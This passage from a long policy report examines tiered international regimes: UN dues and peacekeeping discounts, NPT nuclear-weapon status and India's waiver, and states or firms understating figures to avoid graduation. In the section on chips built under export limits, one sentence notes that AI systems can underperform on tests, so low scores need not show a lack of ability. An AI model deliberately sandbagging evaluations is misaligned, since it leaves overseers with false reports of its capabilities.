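
If the imaginary country's income doubled while its debt, its population and the rest of the world stayed the same, its rate would more than triple, to about 0.41 per cent, because it would earn a larger share of world income and lose most of its discount. Once it passed the world average, it would start paying for other countries' discounts.

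The cap for LDCs, like the debt deduction, depends on a country's tier. At its present income, Bangladesh would owe roughly 0.17 per cent of the UN budget without the cap. If the budget were $3.7 billion, roughly its size in 2025, leaving the LDC list would raise Bangladesh's dues from $370,000 to about $6 million a year. That increase is small compared with the tariffs its exporters would face.

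### China's share since 2000

The low-income discount helps explain why China's dues have grown so fast. The table shows China's share of the regular budget, rounded to one decimal place.

| Scale | China's share |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.0% |
| 2001–2003 | 1.5% |
| 2004–2006 | 2.1% |
| 2007–2009 | 2.7% |
| 2010–2012 | 3.2% |
| 2013–2015 | 5.1% |
| 2016–2018 | 7.9% |
| 2019–2021 | 12.0% |
| 2022–2024 | 15.3% |
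| 2025–2027 | 20.0% |

China's share of the budget now exceeds its share of world income, which is about 17 per cent, so it has probably lost its discount and started paying for poorer states' discounts. Japan's share has fallen from a peak of 20.573 per cent in 2000 to 6.930 per cent now, according to Arab News. Japan needed no special procedure to get this reduction, because the same formula both raises and lowers dues.

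China is still on the DAC's list of aid recipients and calls itself a developing country at the WTO. It could take on a fifth of the UN's budget without giving up either position, because the formula for UN dues does not depend on whether a state is classed as developing. That may be why the increase in its dues met less resistance than a change of status would have.

The increase came late, however. The current scale uses incomes from 2017 to 2022, so China's dues in 2027 will depend partly on what it earned ten years earlier. This delay saves a country money while it is growing quickly.

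### Peacekeeping discounts

The UN charges for peacekeeping separately. It starts from each state's regular rate and applies a discount that depends on the state's level. The General Assembly set out these levels in December 2000:

| Level | Members | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| A | Permanent members of the Security Council | None, and they pay a surcharge |
| B | All states not in another level | None |
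| C | Brunei, Kuwait, Qatar, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | 7.5% |
| D | Income per person below 2 times the world average | 20% |
| E | Below 1.8 times | 40% |
| F | Below 1.6 times | 60% |
| G | Below 1.4 times | 70% |
| H | Below 1.2 times | 80%, or 70% by choice |
| I | Below the average | 80% |
| J | LDCs | 90% |

The permanent members of the Security Council pay for the discounts that other states receive on peacekeeping dues. China's rate rises from 20.004 per cent for the regular budget to 23.7851 per cent for peacekeeping (United Nations, *Peacekeeping Assessments*, 2025). At the same ratio, the American rate rises from 22 to about 26.2 per cent.

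States that move up one level pay the new rate at once. Those that move up two levels have two years to adjust, and those that move up three or more have three. Suppose an oil exporter's income rises from 1.1 to 1.7 times the world average between two scales. It moves up three levels, from H to E, and its discount falls from 80 to 40 per cent. It previously paid 20 per cent of its regular rate, and over the next three years it pays about 33, 47 and then 60 per cent. The size of the move determines the transition period, so the state does not have to request it.

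States may also volunteer for a higher level. When the Assembly adopted the system, Estonia, Hungary and Israel were among those that agreed to give up discounts. States can only volunteer to pay more, so they can't use this option to avoid graduation. Level C is a more questionable exception, because the Assembly listed its members by name and gave them a small discount even though they were rich enough for level B.

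### Who can change the formula

The Assembly could rewrite the formula every three years, but it has used the same method since the 2001–2003 scale, according to a United Nations report on peacekeeping rates. Members usually settle the scale by consensus, and any change would raise somebody's dues. The formula is therefore hard to reform, and a state that dislikes its new rate can't easily escape it, because it would have to reopen every other state's rate too. Officials have some discretion over the data. For the current scale, they replaced market exchange rates for Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela because those rates would have distorted the national income figures.

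The last major change to the formula came in 2000, when members agreed to cut the ceiling on any one state's share from 25 per cent to 22 per cent. Only the United States was paying the maximum, and Congress had made the payment of American arrears conditional on the cut. The other governments had already set their budgets for 2001, so the American businessman Ted Turner gave $34 million to cover the gap in the first year.

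Developing countries have complained ever since that the ceiling protects the richest member and contradicts the principle that states should pay according to their means. The United States earns about a quarter of world income, so the ceiling saves it roughly 3 per cent of the budget, or about $110 million a year, which the other members pay instead. Defenders of the ceiling usually argue that an organisation should not depend too heavily on one government. This concern is reasonable, because late American payments have repeatedly left the UN short of cash, but it would justify a lower ceiling just as well. The present figure came from a bargain over unpaid bills.

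China has objected to the formula's effects at the World Health Organization. When the WHO applied the new UN scale to its own dues, China's share rose from 15 to 20 per cent, on top of a planned increase in every member's fees. Health Policy Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* reported that China resisted the planned increase.

States may not pay in full even after a rate is agreed. Since 1995, American law has capped US peacekeeping payments at 25 per cent of the total, so the United States falls further behind each year that its assessed rate is higher. A state that pays late loses its vote in the General Assembly only if it owes at least as much as its dues for the previous two years.

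The UN General Assembly has asked its Committee on Contributions to review the method and report back during the main part of its 2027 session, in time for the next scale. China and other developing countries have long opposed the ceiling, but China's share of the dues is now only two percentage points below it. If that share rises again, China will have a reason to keep the ceiling, although its share of world income in dollars has slipped since 2021.

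## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and states that cross the nuclear threshold

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China are nuclear-weapon states. These five are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council, who pay the surcharge for peacekeeping. Their tier is a privilege, unlike the upper tiers in trade, aid and climate agreements.

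### Two classes and one date

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published online by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), sets different duties for nuclear-weapon states and all other parties. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to give nuclear weapons to anyone or to help other states build them. Under Article II, all other parties promise not to make or acquire such weapons. Article III requires these parties to accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, though each has volunteered some civilian sites. Every party has a right to peaceful nuclear energy. Article VI requires every party to negotiate in good faith on disarmament but sets no deadline for it.

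Article IX(3) of the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967, and every other state is a non-nuclear-weapon state. A state that had built bombs but not exploded one by then doesn't qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. An explosion before that date counts even if the state called it peaceful.

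China had tested in October 1964, so it met the deadline by 26 months. The date had passed by the time the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so no government could qualify by rushing to test a device while diplomats finished the text. The treaty's definition, like the climate convention's lists, reflects the situation at one moment, but a state can ask to be added to those lists.

France and India were among 21 states that abstained when the General Assembly voted on the treaty in 1968, according to the IAEA, but the treaty's cutoff date of 1 January 1967 meant they could join only on different terms. France had tested in 1960, so it joined as a nuclear-weapon state in 1992. India first tested in 1974 and could join only by giving up its weapons.

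### Why the parties cannot move the date

Article VIII lets any party propose an amendment, but a conference to consider it meets only if a third of the parties (64 of 191) request one. The amendment then needs the votes of a majority of all parties, or 96, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sits on the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors. Each of more than thirty governments can therefore block an amendment on its own.

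The same governments must ratify the amendment before it takes effect, and even then it binds only the states that have ratified it. The IAEA Board usually includes countries such as Japan, Germany and Brazil, which have advanced nuclear industries and gave up the option of building a bomb. They would have little reason to ratify a change that rewarded a country for keeping that option.

The treaty originally had a term of 25 years, which might have given the parties a chance to renegotiate. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely without changing the definition of a nuclear-weapon state.

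### The states that the definition does not fit

Four states have nuclear weapons but are not nuclear-weapon states under the treaty. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that they had about 490 of the world's 12,241 warheads in January 2025. The Straits Times' *UN nuclear non-proliferation talks fail* reports the institute's world total.

| State | First nuclear test | Relation to the treaty |
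|---|---|---|
| India | 1974 | Never joined |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined |
| Israel | None acknowledged | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | Joined in 1985, announced withdrawal in 2003 |

Legally, the parties must treat all four as non-nuclear-weapon states. Article I therefore bars the five from helping India build nuclear weapons, although India itself has no duties under the treaty. A United Nations paper records that, at a preparatory meeting for the 2026 Review Conference, the parties again called on states outside the treaty to join without preconditions "as non-nuclear-weapon States". To join on those terms, India or Israel would have to disarm first.

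North Korea's position is less clear. Article X requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it needed to give only one more day's notice. The other parties have never decided whether this withdrawal was valid, and the number of parties reaches the UN's figure of 191 only if North Korea is still counted.

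After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1172 on 6 June. The Council recalled that under the NPT neither country could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state, and urged both to join the NPT and the nuclear test ban treaty "without delay and without conditions" (United Nations, 1998). It imposed no sanctions, and neither country complied. The five permanent members, all nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, had an obvious interest in keeping that status to themselves, but the other ten members also voted for the resolution.

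### India's exemption

India's first test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear sales. In 1992 its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if that state accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities. India refused because this would have opened its weapons programme to inspection.

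The United States began to make an exception in July 2005. In a joint statement with India's prime minister, President Bush called India a "responsible state with advanced nuclear technology", which described its capability without conceding any status under the treaty. The exception then took three main steps:

1. **Separation.** In March 2006 India published a plan to divide its civilian facilities from its military ones. By 2014 it would put 14 of its 22 power reactors, some of them still under construction, under safeguards. The other eight stayed outside, along with its fast breeder reactors, and India alone would decide whether future reactors were civilian.
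2. **Safeguards.** The IAEA's Board approved an agreement in August 2008 that covers the facilities India lists. India agreed to permanent safeguards but reserved the right to take unspecified "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies stopped.
3. **The waiver.** On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule on full safeguards. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had wanted the exemption to end automatically if India tested again. The group settled for consultations, after India's foreign minister repeated his country's voluntary moratorium on testing.

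India later accepted an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA more information, though much less than the standard version requires. India's overall commitments fall between those of the treaty's nuclear-weapon states and those of its non-nuclear-weapon states.

| Subject | What India accepted | What it did not accept |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Safeguards on the civilian sites it lists | Safeguards on all its nuclear material |
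| Testing | A voluntary moratorium | The test-ban treaty or any other legal ban |
| Material for bombs | Support for negotiating a treaty to end production | A halt to its own production |
| Exports | The suppliers' export rules, and no sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to states without it | The duties of Article I as a treaty obligation |
| Disarmament | General support for abolishing nuclear weapons | Article VI or any limit on its arsenal |

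Supporters argued that inspecting some Indian reactors was better than inspecting almost none, and that a large country with strict export controls should help uphold the system. Critics replied that India received most of the nuclear trade that other states had earned by giving up the bomb. Imported uranium also let India keep more of its scarce domestic supply for weapons. India gained more than it conceded, since it could keep building warheads and most of the new inspections covered reactors for which it already wanted foreign fuel.

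Pakistan asked for similar treatment. The United States refused, citing the network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. China still built more reactors in Pakistan, claiming that an older agreement covered them. The exemption applied to one named country, and other states had no published test to meet.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group again had to decide how to treat states outside the NPT in 2016, when India applied for membership and Pakistan followed a week later. Members decide by consensus, and China wanted them to agree on criteria for all such applicants before considering any individually. India pointed out that France had belonged to the group for years before it joined the treaty.

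Late that year Rafael Grossi, then an Argentine diplomat working for the group's chair, circulated a draft with nine commitments. An applicant would separate its civilian and military facilities, put the civilian ones under safeguards, bring an additional protocol into force, promise not to conduct nuclear tests, and explain how it would support the test-ban treaty. A new member from outside the NPT would also agree not to block another such applicant, so that India could not enter first and shut Pakistan out.

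India had already done most of what the draft required, so critics thought it asked too little. China did not accept it as a basis for admission, and the group has admitted neither country. India can buy reactors under the waiver, but it has no vote on the suppliers' rules. In 2011 the group tightened those rules so that members should not sell enrichment and reprocessing technology to states outside the NPT.

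### South Africa gives up its weapons

South Africa moved in the other direction. It secretly built six nuclear devices in the 1970s and 1980s and was working on a seventh when President de Klerk ended the programme. South Africa dismantled the devices, joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state in July 1991 and disclosed the programme in March 1993. IAEA inspectors then checked the country's records and facilities.

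No other state had to approve the change. The treaty defined South Africa as a non-nuclear-weapon state throughout, so it only had to make its conduct match that status. The treaty probably did little to cause the decision to disarm, which came as the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and the government wanted to escape its isolation before handing over power. But the treaty gave South Africa a recognised way to prove that it had disarmed.

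Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined on the same terms in 1993 and 1994 and sent the Soviet weapons on their territory to Russia. Ukraine received security assurances in return, but Russia has since invaded it twice, so a government considering disarmament today would find Ukraine's experience less encouraging than South Africa's.

### Capability without a weapon

A threshold state has the material and skill to build a bomb fairly quickly but has not built one. Japan, for example, owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. The IAEA estimates that 8 kilograms could be enough for a bomb. The treaty still puts Japan in the same class as Tuvalu, because Article II prohibits making a weapon while Article IV protects peaceful technology that can bring a state close to one.

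This can work when inspectors have full access, as they do in Japan. It has worked less well in Iran, where they lacked that access. In 2015 Iran and six powers agreed on what amounted to a special tier for Iran alone, which limited it to enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent and keeping 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

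The Insider's *AP* reports that the IAEA estimates Iran has 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, the stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in a bomb. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one weapon, so the stock could supply about ten weapons if enriched further.

Inspectors cannot confirm that the material is still there. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports, from a confidential IAEA document of 13 November 2026, that inspectors have not returned to the three sites Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and that Iran refuses to let inspections resume while the United States threatens more attacks. In September the IAEA's Board had referred Iran to the Security Council. *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*, from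 Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Hezbollah, gives the vote as 23 to three.

Iran is still a party to the treaty and officially denies seeking a weapon. But *Nucléaire en Iran* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026) reports that on 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called on the authorities to consider leaving. Members of parliament have submitted withdrawal bills. *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026) describes a statement in which a hardline faction objected to the treaty's division of states into haves and have-nots and argued that recent wars proved the need for a deterrent.

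Their argument has some force, since two nuclear-armed states bombed safeguarded facilities in Iran, while North Korea built its arsenal without being attacked. But Iran had enriched uranium far beyond any ordinary civilian need and failed for years to explain undeclared material. If Iran left the treaty and tested a weapon, it would no longer be bound by Article II after three months' notice, but it would still not be a nuclear-weapon state under Article IX.

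### The 2026 Review Conference

Iran was also central to the parties' latest five-yearly review. It ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third review in a row to fail. The last draft said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats who said the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected this and objected that an earlier condemnation of the attacks on its facilities had been dropped.

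Article II already forbids Iran to acquire a nuclear weapon while it remains a party to the treaty. Read literally, "never" would go further, because it would also apply after a withdrawal. The sentence would have singled out one non-nuclear-weapon state, although a conference document could not have changed the treaty.

In *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, Sethi and Samudra (2026) attribute the review conference's failure to reach consensus to structural problems in the treaty, and changes to the draft outcome document support their explanation. An early version stated that the treaty's indefinite extension did not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. The final version omitted that sentence, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Without it, the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty could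 more easily treat their position as permanent.

Negotiators also dropped the paragraph on North Korea, apparently because Russia objected. The parties failed to agree even on a statement about the only country that joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal and built a bomb. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) holds Russia and the United States equally responsible for weakening the treaty. The next conference is in 2031.

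### Whether a path upward would reward crossing

If the treaty had defined a nuclear-weapon state as any state that had exploded a nuclear device, India would have qualified on the day of its 1974 test. A party to the treaty could also have qualified by breaking Article II, which would no longer have applied to it after a successful test. The closer a state came to having a bomb, the more it would have gained by finishing and testing one.

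A rule that let more states become nuclear-weapon states would also have weakened the promise that non-nuclear-weapon states make to each other. Japan can more easily forgo nuclear weapons if South Korea cannot legally become a nuclear-weapon state, and vice versa. The treaty's fixed cutoff date gives both governments that assurance, at least in law.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. American security guarantees, cost and export controls also limited the spread, so the treaty is only part of the reason, and its cut-off date a smaller part still. The four newcomers seem to have built weapons mainly for protection from their enemies rather than for legal status, so the cut-off date did not remove their main reason for building them.

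Its main drawback is that the newcomers have the duties of neither class. They have no treaty obligation to negotiate on disarmament, though this matters less because Article VI has constrained the five so little. It is more serious that they are not bound by Article I, since Khan's network operated from Pakistan, which had never promised to keep nuclear technology from spreading.

India's waiver also weakens the claim that a fixed date denies newcomers any reward. India gained access to nuclear trade without giving up its weapons, though it waited 34 years after its first test and never gained recognition as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. No NPT member has built a bomb since the waiver, so there is little evidence that it encouraged others. But a government can reasonably conclude that a large and useful enough country may one day get an exemption too.

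In 2004, Avner Cohen and Thomas Graham proposed that India, Pakistan and Israel sign a separate agreement that would let them keep their weapons but bind them to duties like those of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, including the ban on helping others acquire nuclear weapons. This would fill the gap in Article I without amending the treaty. But it would come close to the recognition that the Security Council refused in Resolution 1172, and Israel would have to acknowledge an arsenal it has never confirmed.

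The Security Council took a narrower step the same year, after Khan's sales became public. Resolution 1540 requires every UN member, whatever its position under the NPT, to control nuclear exports and outlaw efforts by private groups to obtain nuclear weapons. It gave Pakistan and India binding duties without changing their class, but it does not limit their arsenals.

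## How states understate development or capability to avoid graduation

A government that wants to stay in an easier tier can openly ask for more time, as Bangladesh did, or try to keep its figures below the threshold. One way is shading, which means misstating a number by just enough to stay on the better side of a line. Companies also shade their figures, and some stay under a threshold without misstating anything, by hiring fewer people or selling a weaker product.

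### When shading pays

A party gains from shading when:

yearly benefit kept × years gained > cost of distortion + chance of detection × penalty

Distorted figures can harm the party that reports them. A government that understates the size of its economy, for example, makes its debts look larger relative to its income and may have to pay more to borrow.

Suppose a country's income has just reached $1,300 a person, the threshold above which it loses grants and cheap loans worth $80 million a year. Its income grows by 3 per cent a year after inflation, while the threshold rises only with inflation. If the country understates its income by 6 per cent, it appears to cross the threshold about two years late and keeps $160 million. Understating costs it $20 million, and a one-in-four chance of a $200 million penalty adds an expected cost of $50 million. The country therefore gains $90 million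 on average by understating its income.

The gain depends on how fast the country is growing. At 12 per cent a year, the same understatement would delay graduation by only about six months. That delay would be worth some $40 million, which would no longer be enough to justify understating.

Donors could instead withdraw the $80 million gradually as income rises, until nothing is left at $2,600 a person. Understating an income of $1,300 by 6 per cent would then hide $78 a person and preserve about $4.8 million a year. Over two years that is roughly $10 million, far less than the $70 million in costs and risks. The government could still gain the full $160 million, but only by understating income throughout the phase-out, which would take more than 23 years at 3 per cent growth, and bearing the distortion and the risk of exposure for all that time. Under a sharp threshold, it could gain the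 same amount with two years of false figures.

Crossing an income cutoff can cost a country a lot of aid. In the sample that Galiani and colleagues used, aid was worth about 9 per cent of national income when a country crossed the cutoff for IDA, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries. Aid then fell by an average of 59 per cent, which would cost such a country about 5 per cent of its income each year, although some of that aid is loans it would have to repay.

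### Reported income near the World Bank's cutoff

Researchers usually look for shading by comparing how many countries report incomes just below a threshold with how many report incomes just above it. A single country slightly below the line isn't evidence of shading. According to *The double edged effects of IDA aid on conflict and governance* (2025), a brief from the Luxembourg research institute LISER, small and almost random fluctuations often decide which side of the IDA cutoff a country is on. But if many governments understate their incomes, countries should cluster just below the cutoff and leave a gap just above it.

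Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017), in *Does it pay to be poor?*, looked for signs of understatement in two versions of GNI per capita. One came from the World Bank's online database, which includes many later revisions, and the other from old printed editions of the *World Bank Atlas*, where the figures were much closer to those first published. They found a pattern consistent with understatement in the printed figures, but only among countries that depended heavily on aid, and found no such pattern in the online data. The result for the printed figures held up under various statistical models, though it weakened somewhat when they left out certain individual countries.

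The best evidence that governments understated their figures is the difference between aid-dependent countries and the rest, because countries with little aid to lose had no reason to do so. It is less clear why the pattern disappears in the revised data. The pattern may have been partly chance, or statisticians may have later corrected the understated figures. By then the early figures would have served their purpose, because the Bank has to decide on the data it has.

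*Interactions Among Donors' Aid Allocations* (Knack, Xu and Zou, 2014) found a similar incentive to understate income. Individual donor governments cut their aid when a country crossed IDA's income threshold, regardless of how much IDA was paying out, so understating income could protect money from several sources at once. But the study found no cluster of incomes just below the threshold, and so no sign that recipient governments acted on the incentive. It still recommended making graduation from IDA more gradual.

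The two studies may both be right. A test on revised figures would miss a bias that the revisions had removed, and a test on all eligible countries could miss one confined to those most dependent on aid. Together, the studies suggest that underreporting of income near the IDA cutoff is at most a limited problem. This may be partly because the World Bank also considers creditworthiness, so a country that reports an income above the cutoff doesn't immediately lose access to the fund.

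### Growth as seen from space

In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), University of Chicago economist Luis Martinez compared satellite records of how brightly each country is lit at night with official figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. Night-time light tends to increase as the economy grows, and governments do not produce the satellite records. Martinez used data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute.

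One study found that the same increase in night-time light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. It estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so a true rate of 2 per cent is reported as 2.7. Other differences between countries, such as larger public sectors or faster electrification, could produce the same gap, but it remained after the study allowed for these.

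This exaggeration is the opposite of what a government would do to keep its aid. An earlier version of the study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?* (2017), shows how the two motives interact. It followed 82 low-income countries that were receiving IDA money at the start of the 1990s, 27 of which rose above the income cutoff by 2008. Autocracies reported more growth than democracies for the same increase in light, but only after they had crossed the cutoff.

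The simplest explanation is that these governments wanted to look successful but restrained themselves while aid was at stake. This does not show that they understated their incomes, because the method compares autocracies with democracies and cannot show whether both were understating. The test is also partly circular, because reported income determines when a country crosses the cutoff, so a government that begins to exaggerate will cross sooner. Martinez obtained similar results with another study's crossing dates and after dropping two countries that had crossed more than once, but neither check fully removes this problem.

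He also broke GDP into its parts to see where the exaggeration came from. Autocracies showed excess growth in investment and government spending, for which statisticians rely heavily on government information. They showed none in household consumption, which statisticians estimate largely from surveys, or in exports and imports, which trading partners also record. A graduation rule that used trade data would therefore be harder to manipulate than one based on total income, although it would measure trade instead of income.

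Martinez compared editions of the World Bank's database from 2005 to 2017 and found that revisions left the gap for 1992–2003 about the same. Revisions seem to have removed whatever bias there was near the IDA cutoff, but not the much broader exaggeration by autocracies.

### Economies that grew overnight

In November 2010 Ghana's statisticians raised their estimate of the economy by about 60 per cent. The revision put Ghana above IDA's income limit and moved it from the World Bank's low-income class to the lower-middle-income one. In 2014 an upward revision of about 25 per cent also moved Kenya up a class. Nigeria's revision that year was larger, at 89 per cent, but Nigeria was already a lower-middle-income country.

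Such jumps have an ordinary cause, though they look suspicious. Statisticians cannot measure every business each year, so they survey the economy thoroughly in one base year and then estimate how much each industry has grown since. Ghana's base year had been 1993, so an industry that hardly existed then, such as mobile telephones, counted for little in the total however fast it grew. When the statisticians moved the base year to 2006, they added more than a decade of missing activity at once.

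Poor measurement can produce the same low figure as deliberate understatement. Jerven, who also worked on the study of the IDA cutoff, argues that development statistics are much less informative than their frequent use implies. Ghana's government published the new figure itself, although this put its cheap loans at risk. But Ghana was also about to start producing oil, and a larger economy made its debts look smaller to lenders. The government may have published the figure when it did because its incentives had changed, or simply because the statisticians had finished.

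A government can also understate its development through neglect, by underfunding its statistics office and continuing to use an old base year for GDP. This costs almost nothing, and outsiders can rarely prove intent. International guidance recommends updating the base year about every five years. A regime that made these updates a condition of staying in the lower tier would make it harder for governments to postpone an unwelcome result, but it would also have to help pay for the surveys.

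### Hidden and inflated emissions

The clearest case of false reporting came from the Montreal Protocol. Developing countries were reporting almost no CFC-11 production well before their 2010 deadline. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues published measurements showing that the gas was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, after 2012.

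A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They used measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, and traced the polluted air back along the winds to its source. Eastern China's emissions were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. They could not locate the rest, partly because many regions have no station close enough.

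The Environmental Investigation Agency found Chinese companies that admitted making insulating foam with CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The companies had good reason to hide this, but there is no public evidence that the national government knew. A state can submit false figures unintentionally because it depends on what companies tell it.

China increased its inspections, and global emissions of the gas fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. The outside measurements took more than five years to expose the problem. They also cannot establish a country's tier under the treaty, because they track emissions rather than consumption, and foam can release its gas for decades after a factory makes it.

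In some schemes, parties gain by reporting more. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits and cost little. Michael Wara calculated in 2007 that a producer could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant.

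The officials in charge foresaw the danger, so they admitted only existing plants and limited how much refrigerant and how much by-product could count. Even so, Lambert Schneider reported in 2011 that two plants had generated less HFC-23 during periods when they could not claim credits for it. He and Anja Kollmuss later found that plants in Russia, which took part in a parallel scheme, increased their waste gases to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for the extra. The European Union, the largest buyer, stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013.

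A state that inflates its baseline has the same motive as one that understates its income, because in both cases the benefit depends on a number the state can influence. The Kigali Amendment gives India and the other Group 2 countries a similar incentive, because their baseline years, 2024–2026, came after the negotiations. A baseline from before the negotiations would remove this incentive, but would leave less room for countries where demand was only starting to grow.

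### Firms with 49 workers and chips just under the limit

Companies provide better statistical evidence than states because there are many more of them. In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees has had to set up a works council, share profits with its staff and meet other obligations. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) studied data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that more than twice as many reported 49 employees as 50. They estimated that the rules cost as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

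Earlier researchers treated the cluster of firms with 49 employees mainly as a sign that firms had really stayed small, which would mean lost jobs and output. Philippe Askenazy and colleagues later compared different official records of the same firms' staff. The cluster was much smaller in the social security data, which employers cannot easily falsify because the records list individual workers. Many of the firms that reported 49 employees apparently had more. That would mean less economic damage than the earlier research implied, but a larger enforcement problem.

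A state can avoid graduation by reporting false figures or by actually holding back its development. A second source of data can expose false figures, because the country's real development is unchanged. But if a country holds back an industry to keep a benefit, its figures are accurate and an auditor will find nothing wrong. Governments rarely do this with national income, because keeping aid is not worth making their population poorer. They are more likely to do it when the criterion is narrow and they can avoid meeting it without giving up much.

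Nvidia, the leading maker of chips for AI, designed chips to stay below an export control limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that reached two limits at once, one on computing performance and the other, 600 gigabytes a second, on how fast a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which kept the computing performance of the restricted A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The H800 was a similar version of a newer chip.

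Nvidia falsified nothing. Its customers lost some performance when they linked many chips together, but the loss was tolerable. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, a model that competed with leading American ones when it appeared in December 2024. The United States had already closed the loophole in October 2023, when it dropped the limit on data exchange and relied on measures of computing performance, which brought both chips under the controls. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had much less computing performance but very fast memory.

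When a threshold's criterion covers only part of what the regulator cares about, those it regulates have a reason to redesign around it. AI systems can also underperform on tests, so a low score does not prove that a system lacks an ability.

### Averages, consecutive years and prestige

A regime can make understatement less rewarding by averaging figures over several years. The UN's income criterion for LDCs covers three years, so a government that understates one year by 6 per cent lowers the result by only about 2 per cent. The World Bank's income figures give less protection. As the Center for Global Development explains, the Bank converts each country's income into dollars at an average exchange rate. This smooths out currency swings, but a government that understates its output for a year still lowers that year's figure by the full amount.

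Requiring several consecutive years above a threshold can make it easier for a country to avoid graduation by understating its income than using a multi-year average would. Under the EU's three-year rule for trade preferences, a country 3 per cent above the line could restart the count by understating its income by about 3 per cent in a single year. Under a three-year average, it would have to understate its income by about 3 per cent every year or 9 per cent in one year. Firms in France have a similar opportunity. Since 2020, several French thresholds have applied only after a firm has spent five consecutive years at or above the limit, and one year below it restarts the count. Combining an average with a waiting period would protect a country from an unusual result while giving less weight to any single year.

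Prestige limits understatement without any action by the regime. Ghana's leaders, for instance, could present the new figures as proof that Ghana was now a middle-income country. In the inequality, prestige reduces a government's gain from staying in the lower tier. If leaders in the invented country valued announcing graduation at more than $90 million, they would report the true figure even if understatement were no more likely to be detected.

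But prestige can also encourage governments to exaggerate their income. In an earlier version of Martinez's paper, the excess growth reported by the least free countries was more than 50 per cent larger in the year before an election. A country that exaggerates its income may graduate before it is ready and lose aid its people still need.

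## Why some rules move states and others do not

Singapore lost its American trade preferences in 1989. It is still a developing country under the Montreal Protocol, it is in neither annex of the climate convention, and at the WTO it has given up only future benefits. These differences must come from the rules and from who applies them, because Singapore's level of development is the same under every regime and nobody suggests that it falsified its figures.

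The table compares the eight cases, with aid and UN dues on separate rows because they work differently. The years run from when a country first met the criterion or, if a rule requires three years in a row, from the first of those three.

| Regime | Criterion | Who decides | Review | Party's consent needed? | States moved up | Years to exit | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | A list, plus consumption per person until 1999 | The parties | None | In practice, yes | 5 | No exit criterion | By application |
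| Climate convention | None (named lists) | The parties | One, by 1998 | Yes | 8 into Annex I, none into Annex II | No criterion | By amendment |
| WTO status | None (self-declaration) | Each member | None | Yes | None, but 6 gave up new benefits | No criterion | Not needed |
| World Bank's IDA | Income and creditworthiness | Bank staff and IDA's deputies | Every 3 years | No, but the country must request the credit assessment | 46 | 4 for India; about 10 so far for Bangladesh | Yes, used by 13 |
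| LDC list | Income, human assets, vulnerability | UN committee, Council and Assembly | Every 3 years | No | 9 | 8 for Laos | Yes, by a stricter test; never used |
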